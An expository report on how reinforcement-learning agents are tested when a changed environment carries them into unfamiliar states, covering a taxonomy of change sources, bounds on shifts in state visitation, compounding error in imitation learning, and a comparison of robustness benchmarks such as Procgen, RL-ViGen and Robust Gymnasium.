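# Testing how learned agents cope with the new states that a changed environment puts them in

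## Policies, states and what counts as a change in the environment

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for what follows, and gradually learns behaviour that collects more reward. Researchers have used the method to train game players, simulated and physical robots, and language models that operate software by typing commands. They often test an agent in the same environment it was trained in. But when the environment changes, for example because someone polishes a floor, a camera works loose, or a software update renames a command, the agent may land in situations it did not practise in training. This report is about testing for that in advance. Some terms need defining first, because different research groups use the same words for different things.

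### The loop

One example is a delivery robot in an office corridor with twelve doors, numbered from west to east. Every run starts in the mail room, just west of door 1, with a parcel for door 9. At each step the robot can move forward one door, move back one door, wait, or set the parcel down. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) introduces the theory with a similar example, a robot in a large office building whose moves sometimes fall short or go too far and whose sensors sometimes misread a corridor as a corner.

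The *state* is the full condition of the environment at one moment, including where the robot is, how much charge it has left, whether it is still carrying the parcel, and where the cleaner left the cart. The robot has no access to most of this and gets only an *observation*, here a camera image of the stretch ahead. Its *policy* is the learned rule it uses to choose an *action* based on what it has observed. The environment then moves to a *next state*, and the robot receives a *reward*, for example +10 for delivering a parcel to the right door, −5 for a collision, and −0.1 for every step to discourage delay. This loop repeats until the robot puts the parcel down or time runs out, and the whole run is called an *episode*.

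The rule that produces the next state is called the *transition dynamics* and written p(s′ | s, a), the probability of each next state s′ given the current state s and the action a. It is a probability because the same action can have different results. If the robot's motors sometimes stall, "forward" from door 4 might lead to door 5 nine times in ten and leave the robot at door 4 otherwise. Writing the rule this way also assumes the Markov property, which means that once the current state and action are known, nothing earlier affects the probability of the next state.

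The *return* is the total reward over an episode, often with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Murphy (2024) calculates in *Reinforcement Learning* that, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return.

*Partial observability* is the gap between the state and the observation. Several doors may look the same to the camera, and a policy that maps only the latest image to an action has to do the same thing at all of them. Memory helps, as a small example from Kaelbling and colleagues shows. Four squares lie in a row. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a robot that runs into the end of the row stays put.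 Suppose the robot is equally likely to be on any of the three identical squares, moves east and does not find the goal. Its best estimate is now a probability of 0.10 for the first square and 0.45 each for the second and fourth.

That arithmetic depends on the transition dynamics. If the floor changes so that moves succeed only half the time, the same evidence supports 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. A robot that keeps using 0.9 will be badly wrong about where it is, even though its camera works perfectly.

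### What the agent sees, what is there, and what happens next

A smear on the lens changes the robot's observation but not the corridor. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) formalizes this distinction. An adversary alters the observation and the policy chooses an action from it, but the next state depends on the true state and that action. The altered observation can therefore do harm only through the action. If a robot misreads a 7 as a 9, for example, it puts the parcel down at the wrong door, and from then on the state differs from what it would have been.

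A cleaning cart parked across door 6 changes the state. Wheels and carts still behave as before, and a clean camera shows the cart clearly, but the robot may never have encountered a cart there.

Floor polish changes the rule. At door 4, the robot gets the same image and takes the same action as before, but now it slides to a point halfway between doors 5 and 6. It slides again at each step until the polish wears off.

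Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make the same distinctions for a self-driving car. A new location changes the states in which journeys begin, weather and time of day change what the car observes, and a different road surface changes the transitions. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt Using Minimal Data?* (2026) divides changes another way, separating changes of image or wording from those that require the policy to act differently. For example, repainting the walls doesn't change the right action, but putting a cart in the way does.

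Whether a change counts as a change in the state or in the rules depends partly on how one describes the environment. If the state includes the slipperiness of the floor, polishing the floor changes the state, while the overall rule (slide further when the floor is slippery) stays the same. Kirk and colleagues take roughly this approach by adding a "context" to the state, such as the seed that generates a game level or the friction of a surface, which stays constant for a whole episode. The robot slides just as far under either description, but the change gets a different label, and people compare these labels when they say what an agent is robust to.

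### Five places where a change can start

The fullest current scheme comes from Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*. They begin with the joint probability of everything in one step of the loop: state s, observation o, action a, next state s′ and reward r. The chain rule of probability splits it into five factors:

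p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, o, a) · p(r | s, o, a, s′)

Two of these simplify. Given the state and the action, the camera image has no further influence on where the robot ends up, so o drops out of the fourth factor. The reward depends on what happened and not on how it looked, so o drops out of the fifth as well:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

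Each factor is a place where a change can originate.

The *initial-state distribution*, p(s₀), gives the probability of each state at reset, before the first action. In the corridor, it changes if runs begin at the lift by the east end instead of in the mail room. Only the first state has its own factor, since the dynamics produce each later state from the step before. Wibowo and colleagues therefore treat a change in state visitation (how often the robot is in each state) as an effect, never a source.

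The *observation mechanism*, p(o | s), describes how a given state produces a reading. It changes if, for example, the camera slips on its mount and a doorway that used to appear in the middle of the picture now appears at its edge.

*Policy implementation*, p(a | s, o), is the least familiar entry. It separates the policy that training optimises from the machinery that executes it. Suppose the building's owner moves the trained network to a cheaper chip that rounds its numbers. The robot has learned nothing new, yet wherever "forward" and "wait" had almost equal scores, the rounding can tip the choice. Ordinary learning updates do not count as a change of this kind. (The s in the formula is a formality: the robot still acts on its observations and memory alone.)

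Polishing the floor changes the *transition dynamics*, p(s′ | s, a). A cart that has always rolled one door per step does not change them, because it follows a constant rule even though the corridor looks different at each step. The dynamics would change if the cart started rolling two doors at a time, or at random.

The *reward mechanism*, p(r | s, a, s′), changes if the owner decides to deduct 1 point for a collision instead of 5. A robot that has stopped learning, and whose policy takes no reward as input, will drive exactly as before, but its score will change.

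Other schemes divide the agent-environment loop differently. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of test environments, has three "disruptors": one for what the agent receives (including the reward it is shown), one for its actions and one for the environment. A faulty motor that distorts the chosen action falls under the action disruptor. Wibowo and colleagues put such noise under transition dynamics, because *a* stands for the action before the noise. Elsewhere they describe *a* as the executed action, so the category is less clear-cut than it looks in the formula.

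How to classify repainted walls matters more. Wibowo and colleagues treat the paint as part of the initial state because it is set at reset. They assign a lamp that moves during the episode to the dynamics, and only the camera's own properties to the observation mechanism. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library for robust reinforcement learning, groups colour, lighting and camera changes as acting mainly through the observation. Either convention is workable, but "robust to observation changes" covers much more under *RobustRLlib*'s, and the choice also determines how published benchmark results look when re-sorted by source of change.

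The scheme has no separate factor for interventions that change the state in the middle of an episode, such as a passer-by lifting the robot from door 4 and setting it down at door 11. Within an episode, the scheme provides only for transitions, so the natural way to treat such an intervention is as a change to the dynamics that lasts one step.

Changes in the environment don't always show in the agent's first observations. Wibowo and colleagues describe an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and has an accurate camera. The probability of starting on the left then drops to 0.3, and at the same time the camera becomes a mirror, so that right looks like left. "Left" still appears in 70% of first images, so a record of those images alone would show no difference, even though each image now corresponds to the opposite side. The change can become detectable once the agent moves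 and the image shifts in the wrong direction.

### Before the run or during it

Polishing the floor tests the robot differently depending on when it happens. Wibowo and colleagues distinguish changes that occur between training and testing from changes that occur during operation. In the first case, the robot might learn on a dull floor and make its first real delivery on a shiny one. They call this relation *out-of-distribution*, meaning that the test conditions differ from those represented in training. In the second case, a pipe might burst near door 5 in the robot's third month of service. The same robot can face both kinds of change, which they treat as a combined case.

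A *perturbation* is a specific change that an evaluator makes to a state, an observation, a rule or a tool. A *preset perturbation* is in place before the agent's first action in an episode, and a *mid-run change* happens after it. These terms do not match the two timings exactly. Floor polish applied on Tuesday night changes the corridor during the robot's working life, but it is preset for every delivery on Wednesday. The context formalism of Kirk and colleagues covers Wednesday's deliveries but not the burst pipe, because it defines the context as fixed within an episode.

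Changes during operation also differ in pattern. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of agents that adjust using what they hold in memory, examines which component changes, how the change unfolds over time, and what evidence of it reaches the agent. If cleaners polished a floor every Friday and left no visible sign, the change in dynamics would be recurring and hidden. An agent could in principle learn to recognise Fridays, but that would not help it deal with the pipe.

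*Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) lists seasons, ageing hardware, markets, regulation and owners who revise their goals as causes of change in the environment. It also includes the agent's own influence. For example, a recommendation system that keeps suggesting one sort of content alters its users' tastes.

### Coping at once and improving with experience

*Zero-shot robustness* is how well an agent performs after a change with no further training. If the robot delivers its first parcel on the polished floor, that delivery is evidence of zero-shot robustness. *Adaptation* is improvement through experience of the changed conditions, as when the robot overshoots all morning but delivers reliably by the afternoon.

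Zero-shot generalisation and adaptation overlap when an agent has memory. For example, a robot whose network no longer changes might overshoot doors 1 and 2, then use its record of the episode to brake earlier from door 3 onwards. Kirk and colleagues would call this zero-shot, because they rule out extra training and extra data from the test environment but let the policy use everything it has seen within the episode. Wibowo and colleagues would call it adaptation, because they count any use of experience after the change as adaptation, even when the network's parameters stay frozen. An evaluator can avoid this disagreement by reporting how the agent did at first, how much it improved, and whether its parameters changed.

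The same terms apply to agents built from language models. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) study agents that work in a terminal, a text window for typed commands. The state is the machine's files and settings, an action is a command, and the observation is the text that comes back. In one of their examples, a folder that the agent expects to write to has become read-only, and nobody tells the agent. They count an agent as having adapted only if it revises its approach and completes the original task within the same run, for instance by restoring its write access.

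Researchers still disagree about which ability matters more. *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* concedes that a fixed policy is enough where the environment stays within what the agent can represent, but argues that agents in real deployments should never stop learning. Kirk and colleagues reply, in effect, that even an agent that keeps learning must perform acceptably from the start to be safe to deploy, and that each update to a high-stakes system may require its operators to repeat an expensive audit. Their argument seems stronger for the first hours after a change, when the agent has little experience to learn from, but it weakens as the change persists.

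### Why a high training score leaves the question open

Kirk and colleagues point out that much reinforcement learning research has tested policies in exactly the same environment they were trained in, a practice that image classification researchers would reject because they test on separate data. The usual measure of the difference is the generalisation gap, which is the expected return under training conditions minus the expected return under test conditions. When the two sets of conditions are identical, the gap is zero for every policy, however fragile. Even when they differ, a small gap proves little by itself, because a policy that acts at random does equally badly in both.

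A return is an average over the situations that the policy meets, so it contains no information about what the policy would do elsewhere. For example, one policy for the corridor might read the number plates and stop at 9, while another ignores the plates, counts doorways and stops at the ninth. Both deliver every parcel from the mail room in the same number of steps, so their returns are equal.

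If the runs instead begin at the lift, with the robot facing west, the plate reader still finds door 9, but the counter passes eight doorways and leaves the parcel at door 4. If the runs begin in the mail room again but the lens is out of focus, so that doorways are visible but numbers are not, the counter delivers the parcel correctly and the plate reader gets lost. No amount of testing in the original corridor would have distinguished the two policies, and testing only one of these changes would have favoured the policy that fails under the other. Wibowo and colleagues therefore ask anyone who claims robustness to specify which component changed, when it changed, and which particular changes they tested.

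## How a change carries an agent into unfamiliar states

The plate-reading robot and the doorway-counting robot earned equal returns until a change put them in situations where they acted differently. A change can do this by moving the agent or an object, by making a familiar action lead somewhere else, or by misleading the agent about where it is, so that it leaves its usual path.

### Routes to a new state

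The most direct way to put an agent in an unfamiliar state is to move the agent or an object around it. If someone parks a cart across door 6, or carries the robot from door 4 to door 11, the state is new before the robot has done anything. The change can be small. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains an agent on a grid map and then puts obstacles in four cells across the best route, so the agent has to go round them through cells it had little reason to enter before. The paper counts even freeing a single cell as a major shift.

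The timing of a push also matters. In their survey of deliberately harmful perturbations, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) separate pushes that come between the agent's choice and its effect from pushes that come after the effect. Suppose the robot is at door 9 and chooses to set the parcel down. If a passer-by shoves it to door 8 after that choice but before the parcel is released, the parcel lands at door 8. If the shove comes between two actions, the robot gets a new image from door 8 and can still correct itself.

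Altered dynamics carry an agent into unfamiliar states more gradually. *JEPA-TTT* (2026), which studies robots that adapt to such changes, keeps everything else about the task the same, including the starting conditions. The robot therefore takes its usual first action on the polished floor, but it ends up in a different place and chooses its second action from there, so its path begins to diverge from the usual one.

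An altered observation can do harm only through the agent's actions. Schott and colleagues analyse policies that look only at the latest observation. For these policies, an altered observation affects the rest of the run only if it changes the action at that same step, whereas altered dynamics at a single step affect everything afterwards. A robot with memory, however, could store a wrong door number now and act on it ten steps later.

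The indirect route can still do more damage. Wibowo and colleagues cite an experiment by Gu and colleagues on a simulated running body that earned a return of 5,751 without noise. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 cut this to 901 when it affected the observations and to 3,790 when it affected the actions. (The two disturbances share a number but are not necessarily equally strong.)

A new pattern of visited states does not by itself reveal its cause. If the robot is east of door 9 more often than before, the floor may be slippery, the lens may be dirty, or its runs may now begin at the lift. The robot may also have kept learning, which changes where it goes even in an unchanged building. Wibowo and colleagues leave open the problem of identifying an unknown cause from such data.

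### Counting visits

To measure the effect, one needs a number for how often the agent is in each state. The *discounted state visitation distribution* is

d(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here Pr(sₜ = s) is the probability that the agent is in state s at step t, and γ is the discount factor from the return. The factor (1 − γ) makes the weights add up to 1. Equivalently, if the run stops with probability 1 − γ after every step, d(s) is the probability that the agent is in s when the run stops. With γ = 0.99, the run lasts about 100 steps on average.

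Early states get more weight than late ones. With γ = 0.99, the first 69 states carry half the total weight, and a passer-by who moves the robot at step 100 can affect at most 36.6% of the total. This version of visitation is useful because the return weights rewards in the same way, so the expected return equals the average reward under d divided by 1 − γ.

The *L1 distance* between the old visitation d and the new visitation d′ is the sum of |d′(s) − d(s)| over all states. It ranges from 0, when the two are identical, to 2, when they have no state in common. Half this distance is the share of visits that have moved to different states.

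### How far the visits can move

In *Configurable Markov Decision Processes*, Metelli, Mutti and Restelli (2018) study problems in which someone can adjust both the environment and the policy. For example, a driver can choose both the tyres and the driving style. They therefore need a limit on how much the distribution of visited states shifts when the environment or the policy changes.

Let P(s′ | s) be the probability of going from state s to state s′ in one step when the agent follows its policy. It combines the policy's choice of action with the transition dynamics. Let P′ be this probability after the change, and let μ be the initial-state distribution, which stays the same.

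The derivation begins with a balance equation. A visit to s′ is either the start of a run or the result of a step from some earlier state:

d(s′) = (1 − γ) μ(s′) + γ Σₛ d(s) P(s′ | s)

The same equation holds for d′ and P′. Subtracting one from the other removes the starting term:

d′(s′) − d(s′) = γ Σₛ d′(s) P′(s′ | s) − γ Σₛ d(s) P(s′ | s)

Next, add and subtract γ Σₛ d(s) P′(s′ | s), which is where the agent would land if it started from its old places and moved by the new rule:

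d′(s′) − d(s′) = γ Σₛ [d′(s) − d(s)] P′(s′ | s) + γ Σₛ d(s) [P′(s′ | s) − P(s′ | s)]

The first sum carries forward a difference that already exists. The second adds the difference that the changed rule creates in one step.

Now take absolute values and add up over all s′. The probabilities P′(s′ | s) sum to 1 for each s, so the first part is at most γ times the L1 distance between d′ and d. In other words, moving two distributions by the same rule cannot push them further apart. The second part is at most γD, where

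D = Σₛ d(s) ‖P′(· | s) − P(· | s)‖₁

is the L1 change in one-step transitions, averaged over the old visitation. Together:

‖d′ − d‖₁ ≤ γ ‖d′ − d‖₁ + γD

Moving the first term to the left and dividing by 1 − γ gives the bound:

‖d′ − d‖₁ ≤ γ/(1 − γ) · D

With γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 99.

D is an average over the old visitation, so a change affects it only in states the agent used to visit. If cleaners polish the floor beyond door 9 and the robot never goes there, D is zero and the robot's visits don't change. If the starting distribution μ changes, it no longer cancels in the derivation and leaves an extra term. This term is at most the L1 distance between the old and new starting distributions, without the multiplier.

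This account also covers misread observations, at least for a policy without memory, because they change how often the policy chooses each action in a given state. Metelli and colleagues split D into a part for changed action choices and a part for changed dynamics. *FERPO* (2026), which analyses a training method, uses the same kind of argument for a fixed environment and a changing policy.

### A one per cent slip

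Suppose all states fall into two regions, familiar and unfamiliar. Before the change, the agent starts in the familiar region and never leaves. After the change, it has a 1% chance at each step of entering the unfamiliar region, and once there it never returns.

The probability that it is still in the familiar region at step t is 0.99ᵗ. With γ = 0.99, the familiar share of its discounted visits is therefore

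0.01 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) = 0.01 / 0.0199 ≈ 0.503

and the unfamiliar share is about 49.7%. A 1% change in one step has moved almost half the visits. The L1 distance is 0.995. For the bound, the transition probabilities from the familiar region have gone from (1, 0) to (0.99, 0.01), an L1 change of 0.02, so the limit is 99 × 0.02 = 1.98.

Now let the agent return from the unfamiliar region with probability q at each step. The balance equation gives an unfamiliar share of

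0.0099 / (0.0199 + 0.99q)

With q = 10%, that is about 8.3%. The slip is as likely as before, but the agent soon gets back.

| Chance of return per step | Unfamiliar share of visits | L1 distance | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.7% | 0.995 | 1.98 |
| 1% | 33.2% | 0.664 | 1.98 |
| 10% | 8.3% | 0.167 | 1.98 |
| 50% | 1.9% | 0.038 | 1.98 |

The bound stays the same in every row because it averages over the old visits, which were all in the familiar region. What happens after a slip does not enter into it. An exact formula in *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2021) does include it. With d written as a column of numbers, P as a matrix and I as the identity matrix,

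d′ − d = γ (I − γP′)⁻¹ (P′ − P) d

The right-hand part, (P′ − P)d, is how much probability the change sends to different states in one step. The inverse matrix accounts for where that probability goes next in the new environment, including any return. In the example, it multiplies the one-step effect by about 50 when the agent never returns and by about 8.4 when the agent returns 10% of the time. The bound allows for a factor of 100.

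Even if the agent never returns after a slip, 1.98 is about twice the true distance. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain that bounds of this kind are too large because they assume the change can misdirect a fresh portion of the probability at every step, although an agent that has already slipped cannot slip again. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the old and new distributions at each step. If the one-step L1 change is at most ε in every state, the overlap after t steps is at least (1 − ε/2)ᵗ. With ε = 0.02, the overlap could fall to half after 69 steps. Combining the steps with the discount weights gives an upper bound of 0.995 on the distance, which is exactly the distance in the example without return. The simpler bound is closer to the true distance when the change is smaller. With a slip chance of 0.1%, it gives 0.198,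 and the true distance is 0.180.

### When errors compound

An agent can also leave familiar states through its own mistakes, even when its environment has not changed. The standard case is imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions. The recordings contain only the states the expert visited. One wrong action can take the agent to a state missing from the recordings, where it is more likely to make another mistake. Researchers call this *compounding error*.

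*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the extra cost when a learned policy imitates an expert imperfectly. Suppose each step costs at most 1 and the policy disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the states the expert visits. The policy's extra cost over T steps can then be up to T²ε, which is 10 for ε = 0.001 and T = 100. In the second bound, ε is the probability of disagreement in the states the policy itself reaches. If one wrong action adds at most u to the cost when the expert takes over afterwards, the total extra cost is at most uTε, which is 0.3 for u = 3 and the same ε and T.

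The value of u stays small if the expert can get back on course within a few steps. This condition concerns only what an expert could do from an off-course state, but the learned policy must also know what to do there. Ross and colleagues therefore propose a training method called DAgger, which runs the learned policy, collects the right actions from the expert for the states the policy reaches, and adds them to the training data.

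How quickly errors grow also depends on the system's stability, meaning how sensitive it is to small disturbances. A nudged ball rolls back if it sits in a bowl but rolls further away if it sits on a hilltop. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) uses stability to analyse compounding error. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that with continuous actions, such as steering angles, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the dynamics and the expert are smooth and stable. With discrete actions, the growth is at most polynomial. If the dynamics may be unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can rule out exponential growth.

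These results concern the size of an error, which the L1 distance does not measure. If a robot is always one millimetre off its old path, the L1 distance between its new and old visitation distributions is 2, the same as if it were in another building.

Experiments suggest that compounding error is real but sometimes explains less than people assume. Many robot policies carry out several planned actions before using a new camera image, and a common explanation is that fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to build up. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on a simulated furniture-assembly task in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*. Reducing compounding error had some effect on how many actions the robot should carry out between images, but whether the demonstrator had relied on memory that the robot lacked had a much larger effect. They trained on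 at least 200 demonstrations and suggest that an earlier study may have found a larger role for compounding error because it used less data.

An agent can sometimes recover after entering unfamiliar states. In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), a policy trained on recordings in a driving simulator sometimes left its lane or the road, then steered back and continued along its route. The recordings began at most 25 centimetres and 3 degrees off course, much less than the deviations the policy recovered from. The author suspects that the policy generalised from the small corrections in the recordings, but has not yet measured how often it recovers.

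### What the distance leaves out

The bound limits how many visits move to other states, but it doesn't measure how well the policy acts there. Suppose the agent in the two-region example earns 1 point per step in the familiar region, which gives it an expected return of 100 before the change. If it also earns 1 point per step in the unfamiliar region, its expected return stays at 100 after the change. If it earns nothing there, its expected return falls to 50.3 when it has no way back to the familiar region, and to 91.7 when it has a 10% chance of getting back at each step. With or without a way back, the visitation is the same whether or not the agent earns points in the unfamiliar region.

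The distance can be large even if the agent reaches no new states. A robot that now waits longer at door 3 and spends less time at door 8 has shifted its visits between places it knows well. The distance can also be small when the new states are dangerous. If a robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance per step of falling down an unfamiliar stairwell, only about 1% of its discounted visits shift, but each fall may destroy it. An evaluator who wants to know how a policy behaves in such states has to put it there or have a model of both the policy and the environment.

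### Writing a change into a planning model

*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) shows how to put a suspected change into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the formal version of the loop of states, observations, actions and rewards. Its example is a delivery rover that learned in a city with mild weather and then moves to a place with different friction, visibility and wear on its parts.

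They describe the state as a list of variables, such as position, battery charge and the location of a cart. Each variable has its own transition rule, which depends only on the action and on the variables that directly cause it, its "parents". The probability of the whole next state is the product:

T(s, a, s′) = Πᵢ Tᵢ(vᵢ′ | a, parents of vᵢ′)

A change in the environment becomes an *intervention*, a deliberate alteration of one rule in the product while the others stay as they are. A matrix specifies it. The entry pᵢⱼ is the probability that the intervention turns outcome i into outcome j, and each row adds up to 1:

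P(X = xⱼ | parents; σ) = Σᵢ pᵢⱼ P(X = xᵢ | parents)

where σ stands for the intervention.

In the corridor, let X be the number of doors that the robot advances in one step. On a dull floor, "forward" gives 0 doors with probability 0.1 and 1 door with probability 0.9. Suppose a light polish turns one in five single-door moves into a two-door slide. The matrix, with rows and columns for 0, 1 and 2 doors, is

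| Before | 0 doors | 1 door | 2 doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 doors | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 door | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 doors | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The new probabilities are 0.1, 0.72 and 0.18. The rules for the battery and the cart stay the same, although different movements may still lead to different charge levels later. A planner can use the altered rule to calculate the policy's expected return on the polished floor before anyone polishes it.

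If the robot does not know whether the floor is polished, it can keep a joint belief about its state and the intervention, and update it after each observation. Suppose it knows it is at door 4 and gives polish a 50% chance. It moves forward and clearly sees plate 5. This result has probability 0.9 on a dull floor and 0.72 on a polished one, so the chance of polish drops to 0.72 / (0.9 + 0.72), or about 44%. Clearly seeing plate 6 instead would have shown that the floor was polished, because the robot never advances two doors on a dull floor.

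Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that, for a limited number of future steps, the best achievable value remains a piecewise linear and convex function of this joint belief. Many existing planning algorithms rely on that property, so they still apply. The paper has no experiments, and the method needs a causal model and a set of possible interventions from the start.

Data may also fit more than one intervention. In their example, someone alters a fair coin so that it lands heads three times in four. The alteration might turn half the tails into heads, or it might turn all the tails into heads and half the heads into tails. Both fit the observed flips, but they would have different effects on a coin that started out biased. A planner that picked the wrong one could therefore predict correctly under present conditions and still be wrong when they change.

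## What reinforcement-learning benchmarks change and what they leave out

Calculating a policy's return under a suspected change requires a causal model of the environment. Most researchers do not have one, so they usually run the policy in an altered simulator and record its score. Benchmarks make these scores comparable by fixing the tasks, the alterations and the training rules. The strength of a good score as evidence of robustness depends on which parts of the environment the benchmark alters, when, and how strongly.

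### Physical properties and game levels

Early on, research groups mostly tested generalisation on tasks they chose themselves. Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a common protocol with six simulated control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart or making a one-legged robot hop. Two or three physical properties can vary in each problem. In the pole task, these are the pole's length, its mass and the force of each push on the cart. Only the transition dynamics change, while the reward rule stays the same. The agent may not update its network during testing.

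Each problem comes in three versions. The first always uses the standard values. The "Random" version draws new values at every reset from a range around the standard ones, and the "Extreme" version draws them from just outside that range. For example, a pendulum with a standard length of 1 is between 0.75 and 1.25 long in Random, and either 0.5 to 0.75 or 1.25 to 1.5 long in Extreme.

Agents trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, succeeded in 78% of episodes when trained and tested on the standard version, and in 71% when trained and tested on Random. The score for conditions outside the training range, a geometric mean of three train-test pairings, was 48%. These figures are averages across tasks, and results varied widely from task to task. On the hopping robot, the three figures were 86%, 40% and 10%.

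Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that PPO trained on the standard version would struggle at the corners of the Random range and fail completely at the furthest corners of Extreme. The label "Extreme" therefore describes how difficult the settings are for PPO. The 48% helps compare algorithms, but it does not show how often a robot would fail under the variation in friction or weight it would meet in use.

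Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced Procgen in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. The benchmark has 16 video games in which a program builds each level from a random seed. The seed determines the layout, the artwork, and where and when enemies and objects appear. Agents train on 500 levels and then play levels from the generator's full range. Most did much worse on new levels, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels.

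In a second experiment, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on one fixed sequence of levels, roughly as older game benchmarks did. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels. When the levels came in random order, almost nothing the agents had learned carried over.

Procgen's test levels come from the same generator as its training levels, so agents are tested only on levels that generator can produce. A new seed also changes the layout, artwork and enemies together, so a low score does not show which change caused it. Kirk and colleagues argue that benchmarks built purely on generated content do not help progress in zero-shot generalisation. They also recommend benchmarks that vary the reward function, which neither Procgen nor the 2018 protocol does.

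### Cameras, lighting, bodies and noise

Later benchmarks cover more kinds of change. Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2023) argued in *RL-ViGen* that popular benchmarks for agents that act on images had too few tasks and types of change, which encouraged researchers to fit their algorithms to the benchmark. RL-ViGen includes driving, indoor navigation, walking, and manipulation with a robot arm or hand. An agent trains in one fixed scene, then must act without further training in scenes that differ in colours and textures, lighting, camera position, layout or the robot's body.

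The difficulty levels mean different things in different tasks. For the robot arm, harder levels change more things. The easiest level changes the background's appearance, the next adds moving lights and a recoloured arm, and the hardest adds a video playing in the background. For driving, each level is a pair of weather conditions, and the levels differ in how far their images depart from the training images.

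Sometimes it is unclear how many things a test changed. In one test, policies trained on highways had to drive through tunnels, narrow roads and roundabouts, and all the policies did badly. Yuan and colleagues say in one place that this test used hard rain at sunset, and in another that the weather was the same as in training. If it was raining, the scores reflect both the new roads and the new weather.

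Robust Gymnasium offers the widest choice. It has more than 60 tasks, and users can combine its three disruptors, decide whether each disturbance is random or chosen to do harm, and set when it occurs, for example at every step, at intervals, or only during testing. All eight of Gu and colleagues' lists of example tasks offer disturbed observations, actions and rewards, but only the list of standard simulated bodies also offers changed dynamics. Their experiments add changed surroundings for two robot-arm tasks.

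Some of those experiments also measure how well an agent learns in an unstable environment, rather than how robust a finished policy is. In one, gravity on a four-legged body swings between its normal strength and twice that while the agent trains. Because the agent practises under these changes, its score is little evidence of how a finished policy would respond on first meeting stronger gravity.

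The table describes the four benchmarks using the components that Wibowo and colleagues distinguish.

| Benchmark | Source of change | Timing | Severity levels | Changes combined? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packer and colleagues | Transition dynamics | Preset at each reset | Standard, Random, Extreme | Yes, two or three physical properties at once |
| Procgen, by Cobbe and colleagues | Mainly the initial state | Preset for each level | None (its easy and hard settings apply to training and testing alike) | Yes, one seed sets everything |
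| RL-ViGen, by Yuan and colleagues | Initial state, observation mechanism, transition dynamics | Preset | Two or three in most tests, with a different meaning in each task | Often, especially at higher levels |
| Robust Gymnasium, by Gu and colleagues | Observation mechanism, reward mechanism, transition dynamics (including action noise) | Preset or mid-run | Chosen by the user, such as noise of 0.10 or 0.15 | Possible, but most reported tests use one disruptor |

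A video background counts as a preset change because, although it moves during the episode, it is playing from the first step. Of the four benchmarks, only Robust Gymnasium can introduce a disturbance after the agent has begun to act. For instance, PPO earned less reward on the four-legged body when noise hit its observations every 50 steps than when it hit them every 100. None of the four changes how the policy is implemented, for example by rounding the network's numbers to suit a cheaper chip.

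### Published scores sorted by what changed

Benchmark papers usually group their scores by task or difficulty. Wibowo and colleagues regrouped scores from RL-ViGen and Robust Gymnasium by the component that changed. Grouped this way, the scores show that a method's apparent robustness depends heavily on which component changed.

The clearest case is Adroit, a simulated human-like hand that opens a door, hammers a nail and turns a pen. The six methods tested on it include PIE-G, which starts with an image network already trained on a large photograph collection, and SGQN, which learns which pixels matter to its decisions. Each method's performance loss is the fall in its success rate divided by the rate it reached in training.

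Hard colour changes, which count as changes to the initial state, cut PIE-G's success rate from 86% to 60%, a relative loss of 30%. Hard camera changes, which alter the observation mechanism, cut it to 16%, a relative loss of 81%. SGQN's success rate fell from 89% to 32% under the colour changes (a 64% loss) and to 51% under the camera changes (a 43% loss). An evaluator would therefore prefer PIE-G after testing only colours, but SGQN after testing only camera positions. VRL3 had the highest success rate in training, at 90%, but never succeeded under the colour changes.

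These percentages are approximate because Wibowo and colleagues did not have separate test scores in the unchanged scene. They used a digitising tool to read the training figures off published learning curves, then averaged the last tenth of training. The contrast between PIE-G and SGQN does not depend on these estimates, because the success rates after the change already show it. When the colours changed, PIE-G had a success rate of 60% and SGQN 32%. When the camera changed, the rates were 16% for PIE-G and 51% for SGQN.

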